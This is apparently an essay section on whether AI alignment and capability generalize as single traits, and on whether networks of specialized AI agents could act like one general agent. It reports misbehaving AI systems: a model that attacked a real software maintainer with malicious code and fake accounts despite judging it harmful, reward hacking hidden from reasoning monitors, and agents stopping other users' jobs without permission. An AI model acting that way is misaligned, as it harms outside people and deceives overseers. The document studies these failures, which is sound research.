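How far a trained behavior generalizes also depends on which value the model connects it to. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes two models that were trained on the same preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by support for America. Each model then generalized from cheese to the value in its own documents. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the same training examples can fit more than one goal, but it also suggests that developers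 can influence which goal a model learns.

### Do alignment scores rise together?

Alignment could include honesty, caution, fairness and obedience, and a model might have some of these without the others. Researchers can look for a common factor in scores on alignment tests, as they do with ability tests.

Differences in capability can distort such a comparison. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly followed general capability. More capable models did better on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, partly because those tests reward knowledge, but not on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

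Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, while Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks. The first principal component explained 28.2% of the variance in the alignment scores, but with so few models, it usually explained between 15% and 21% even when the scores were randomly shuffled. When the researchers removed the part of each score that capability could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.063.

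So there seems to be a common factor, but it is weak. Some tests with similar aims were correlated, such as two tests of sycophancy, but two tests of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, were not. On these figures, alignment looks much more like a bundle than capability does.

This may exaggerate the difference. All 13 models came from OpenAI, which trains them in similar ways, while studies of capability often compare very strong models with very weak ones. If all OpenAI models have much the same helpful persona, it could shape their behavior on every test and still add nothing to the correlations, just as an ability that all humans shared equally would add nothing to g. The training experiments are better evidence about what happens inside a model, and they suggest more unity than the correlations do.

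Work on the internals of models also suggests that their good and bad traits are somewhat separate. Qureshi, summarizing research by Owain Evans, describes how researchers compare a model's activity with and without a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, which gives them a way to increase or reduce that trait. Adjusting traits separately would be less useful if a single setting controlled all of a model's good and bad conduct.

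### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

The strongest evidence of separation comes from an incident in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted.

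Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case offline for AISI. They took the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, the model usually said, with about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and exceed the limits of the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions.

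Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack made attacks much less common, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It seems to have followed a direct prohibition much more reliably than its own judgment that the attack was wrong.

This result counts against Millidge's case. The model's ability to judge carried over to an unfamiliar situation, as Millidge would expect, but the model didn't act on its judgment. Millidge also suggested that an AI could stay safe by assuming the worst when it is unsure. Mythos 5 often did the opposite, assuming for poor reasons that its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files.

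Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't test this without details of the training. They also describe some of the model's thinking as "motivated reasoning", in which it concludes that its approach is acceptable without properly weighing the evidence. *may research note*, a 2026 note on the values of language models, describes a similar gap. Models often learn in chats to hold back when they are unsure whether something is safe, but as agents they still take risky steps such as permanently deleting emails.

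Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realize they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think that awareness of the test may explain part of the improvement.

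It also makes the result for Mythos 5 harder to interpret, because a model is right to suspect that a replay is simulated. But the original attack was on a real person, so AISI recommends taking such behavior seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

Models can behave quite differently in another setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. We can't compare the two results directly because the models also differed, but good conduct as a coding assistant would be weak evidence of good conduct in a hacking exercise.

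### Cheating without saying so

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found another kind of separation in 2025. A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks sometimes cheated, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often stated this plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalized reasoning that showed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating at a significant rate but stated such intentions much less often, so the training could easily have been mistaken for a success.

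Developers want an aligned model to avoid shortcuts and to be open about any it takes. This training made the model less open without reliably teaching it to avoid shortcuts. If both behaviors came from a single trait, we would expect them to improve or get worse together. Baker and colleagues concluded that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide a behavior instead of stopping it, and they advised developers not to apply strong pressure of this kind.

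The result also matters for supervision, which Byrnes's more hopeful case depends on. People can correct an AI's behavior only if they can find out what it is doing, and training that makes a model less open removes some of that information.

### Four combinations

Capability and alignment can each be mostly unified or mostly a bundle. That leaves four possibilities, each with different predictions:

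| | Alignment is mostly one trait | Alignment is mostly a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is mostly general | Skills and conduct both spread widely, so a system is good almost everywhere or bad almost everywhere | Skills spread widely, while good conduct stays close to what developers trained |
| Capability is mostly a bundle | Good or bad conduct reaches new fields before competence does | Skills and conduct vary separately from field to field |

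If capability and alignment were each a single trait, a small amount of training, right or wrong, would have broad effects. Developers could learn a lot about a system's conduct in other fields by testing it in one. But any flaw in its alignment would affect every field in which it was skilled, so developers would have to get alignment right before the system became dangerous.

Yudkowsky fears the combination of general capability and bundled alignment. A system would become competent in fields nobody had prepared it for and would have no particular reason to behave well in them. Good results in familiar fields would be misleading, and developers couldn't train good conduct for each new field in advance if competence arrived in all of them at once.

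If capability were bundled and alignment unified, Millidge's view would be closest to the truth. A model that had learned honesty from medical conversations would already be honest about engineering by the time it became good at engineering. This is the safest of the four combinations if the trait is good. If the trait is bad, the model will misbehave everywhere, but it can do serious harm only where it has the skills.

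If capabilities and alignment are both bundles of separate parts, which one generalizes further will depend on the field. Alignment will lag wherever developers put more effort into capabilities or can't see what the system does. No single test could show that such a system was safe, but developers could look for weak points one field at a time and hold back any capabilities that were ahead of its alignment.

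The evidence is closest to the fourth combination, though it doesn't fit any of the four exactly. Current models share some abilities across tasks and have many specialized ones. Training that changes their conduct in one field often changes it in others, but models can also recognize harm without avoiding it, or keep taking shortcuts while hiding them. Abilities and conduct both carry over between fields enough that a mistake in training can have effects where nobody thought to look.

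## Can specialized systems together do what one general agent would?

Developers who check a system's conduct field by field might hold back the skills it can't yet use safely, but the system could get those skills from somewhere else. Systems A and B in the earlier table scored 9, 6 and 3, and 6, 7 and 5, at proving theorems, software engineering and understanding requests. If a program passes each task to whichever system is better at it, the pair scores 9, 7 and 5 and dominates both of its members. For a group of any size, the level on skill *i* is

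gᵢ = the highest level that any member has on skill *i*

Tools and people can also make up for an AI system's weaknesses. For example, a human assistant can keep records for an AI that loses track of long projects. So even if every AI system is a bundle of skills with serious weaknesses, a group of systems may have few.

The formula overestimates how well a group will do on jobs that need several skills at once, because the members have to hand work to each other. Small losses at each handoff add up over a long job, as do small errors at each step. How much a group gains from its members' strengths therefore depends on how well it can divide the work.

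### General capability from bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the fullest account of how AI could become general without any general agent. Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, calls the model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Some services develop other services. When a client wants something that no existing service can do, these development services work out what the client needs, build a system for it, test it and release a stable version. In a talk at EA Global in 2018, Drexler said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The model resembles the box with a chess engine, a calculator and a route planner, but it can also write new programs.

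Such services could be superhuman and still have no reason to seek power. A perfect translator might need to know a great deal about law, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends with the translation, and surviving until next year wouldn't improve that translation. Drexler bases this argument on the orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then superhuman intelligence can go with small, short-lived goals, and the convergence argument doesn't apply to those. Drexler also expects training to narrow a service, because skills it doesn't need cost money.

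A collection of services also needn't act like one agent, even if every member is perfectly rational. Voting theory has a standard example, in which three services rank three plans:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Service 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Service 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose three services each have a consistent ranking of options X, Y and Z. If two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, the majority's preferences go in a circle, and no utility function describes them. In Drexler's model, disagreement among services is also useful, because some can propose plans while others look for faults. Proposers and critics could in theory collude against their users. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by using many different systems, giving each only the information its task requires, and letting none of them remember earlier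 tasks.

People would still make the important decisions. A missile defense system has to react faster than a person can, but people usually have time to think about strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can instead give people equally good options to choose from.

Drexler thinks specialized services could still be dangerous. Criminals could use them, and combinations of them might start to behave like agents without anyone intending it. He also thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, since so many want to, but he hopes that advanced services will by then help to keep those agents under control. Some readers have asked why general agents would arrive later than advanced services. Once a service can plan over the long term, someone could connect it to another that carries out plans. Both would have bounded tasks, but a plan to cure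 cancer could include acquiring money and deceiving regulators, so the plan would involve seeking power even if neither service had goals of its own.

### Would a single agent do better?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argues that Drexler's model faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are hard to divide between services. To write his critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and he couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. People also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in one system.

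Ngo also doubts that people would stay in charge. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, or on how another AI carries it out, has no job left to do. The company might then give the combined system an open-ended goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agrees that giving it such a goal would be dangerous. Even without one, something has to assign work to the services, keep track of long projects and understand the world broadly enough to handle new tasks. If that overseer has goals, it can use every other service to pursue them.

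*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

Developments since then have partly supported both sides. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions coding tools that run teams of agents with a shared task list, and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI got from many agents working together. This is the kind of division of labor that Drexler expected. But the agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, not specialists built separately for each task, which fits Ngo's point about shared faculties. The paper also cites research in which a single agent often matched a team of identical ones, and in which coordination made agents less accurate at sequential tasks.

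Bounded tasks have given less protection than Drexler hoped. He wrote that well-optimized components would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination". But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a bounded evaluation, and apparently attacked to learn how it was scored. Training a system to waste no effort doesn't rule out harmful actions that serve the task.

### A patchwork that nobody designed

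Drexler mostly describes services that developers build and combine on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that general capability will first appear in a network that nobody planned. They call this the patchwork hypothesis, and they define general capability as the ability to do any task that people routinely do.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A assigns the work, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures, and D writes and runs code to find trends. A then combines the results. The group can produce the report even though no single member could. On a larger scale, agents could find each other through standard communication protocols and buy whatever skills they lack. The researchers expect cost to encourage this, since using the best available model for every small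 task would waste money.

Their case relies partly on how uneven individual models were in 2025, when most couldn't finish software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models can now do much longer tasks, which makes it more likely that a single system will reach general ability before a group of specialized ones does. The argument from cost doesn't depend on individual models being weak.

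A patchwork could also improve suddenly. If the specialists already exist and the missing skill is dividing work among them, one better orchestrator could make the network far more capable without any change in the specialists. People could supply other missing skills. Tomašev and colleagues say that a network which set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs would still count as a patchwork general intelligence, in a weaker sense.

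A network of specialized systems might become general without anyone noticing, because developers test models one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that, in many fields, routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a similar category called collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing mind or organization in many general fields. Bostrom expected collectives to do best on problems that split into parts which members can solve in parallel and check separately. He also thought a collective could become a single mind if its members were integrated closely enough. The patchwork hypothesis has a lower threshold, since the network only has to match people, and neither idea requires the group to have a goal.

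### A team in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one of its members would alone. The researchers compared a single agent with nine copies of the same model, one managing the project and the other eight each programming a part of it. They did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

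One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. If the program treats a fraction *f* of patients, the average cost is

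$4,000*f* + $500(1 − *f*) = $500 + $3,500*f*

The budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model's gap on this task was a poor guide to its gap on a second one, a news recommender whose safety goal was to keep misinformation out of the top 50 articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

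Srinivasan and colleagues mainly blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across the models, a single agent caught 24.1 points more cases than a team. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested, discovered and tried to fix the problem, only 3.9 points remained. So these behaviors account for

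(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

of the gap. The AI model that labeled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which might have affected its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. Group chat helped the two newest models somewhat with the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document on what the whole system had to do to be safe, and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. The document alone hardly affected how often teams tested the program, so it probably worked by making each part more cautious. A similar combination worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some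 for unethical requests such as evading sanctions.

The teams seem to have failed because nobody was responsible for the result, although someone who saw only the finished sepsis programs might conclude that the team valued money more than lives. In most cases, appointing a safety lead was enough to bring the team's choices close to a single agent's, whereas a team that really wanted to save money would have had a reason to work around the lead.

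### One agent for each user

In that experiment, the whole team had the same instructions about safety and cost. Paliskara and colleagues instead gave each agent a different user, and made the users' requests compete for something they shared. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. These are the results for two Claude models in three of the settings, when agents in the teams could send each other messages:

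| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic (success rate) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

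The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. At the clinic, when Opus 5's teams failed to book an urgent patient in time, some agent usually had all the facts about that patient but didn't act on them. Opus 5's teams did better there when agents couldn't message each other and had to rely on the calendar and shared notes. With meals and trips, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but often hadn't read it yet.

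Different remedies worked in different settings. On the computing budget, teams of four or eight outperformed the coordinator when a lead ranked the jobs by value. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success rate to 95.3%. For meals and trips, a lead hardly helped, but it did help to have software block an order until the agent had read its messages.

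Most of this looks like a group that nobody is responsible for, rather than one pursuing a bad goal. The agents' goals came from their separate users. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. This is a small example of agents taking control of a shared resource, though each did so for its own user. Runs with such interference usually had better total results than other runs of the same scenario, so total results can improve even when agents ignore each other's users.

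Agents can also behave alike without coordinating. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), copies of a language model that got the same warning kept avoiding the same road, which left all of them worse off. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, and no AI agent did. The AI agents were similar and responded to the same information in the same way, which an observer could mistake for coordination.

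### What would give a group goals?

The orthogonality thesis applies to a group of specialists only if the group has a final goal. The easiest way to give it one is to put an agent with that goal in charge. Armstrong's oracle argument then works much as before, with the network of specialists in place of the oracle, as long as the specialists do what that agent asks.

Without such an agent, the members need a shared goal, or a way to combine their separate goals without creating circular preferences, and a way to hold each other to it. Tomašev and colleagues note that groups such as corporations can have aims that differ from their members' aims, and that copies of one model may have fewer conflicts. But sharing a model isn't enough to give a group a shared goal, since the agents in Paliskara and colleagues' teams were copies of one model and still worked for different users.

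The convergence argument also requires the group to have a goal that lasts beyond the current task, and some part of the group to understand the group's situation and direct the members' skills toward money, computers or influence. A group could include separate systems that are superb at hacking, negotiation and planning and still pose little threat of this kind if nothing connected them. Adding one orchestrator could change that, so testing the members separately would be a poor guide to the danger.

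Selection among groups could also make specialized systems act together like one general agent, without anyone planning it. Suppose two companies run by AI agents start with equal computing power. One company's computing power grows by 10% per quarter because it spends its profits on more machines, and the other's grows by 5%. After ten years, the first company has about 87% of the total, even if none of its agents wanted it to dominate. If others copy its methods, most groups will soon behave the same way. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow toward light, and observes that the world economy already tends to acquire resources, improve technology and keep itself going, though it has no will.

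Selection makes groups that gather resources more common only if groups differ, successful groups last or are copied, and gathering resources brings success. Customers or regulators could instead favor groups that stay small and accept correction. Selection also explains less than planning does, because a group can be selected for gathering resources without deceiving people or preparing to resist a shutdown. If no shutdown has happened before, doing either would normally require a member, or a part of the group, that could foresee one.

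Researchers could test whether a group has a goal by replacing one member with an agent whose instructions conflict with the group's apparent aim. If the group has that aim, the other members would tend to correct the agent, work around it or stop giving it tasks. If the group had only drifted into a pattern of behavior, they would probably carry on with their own work.
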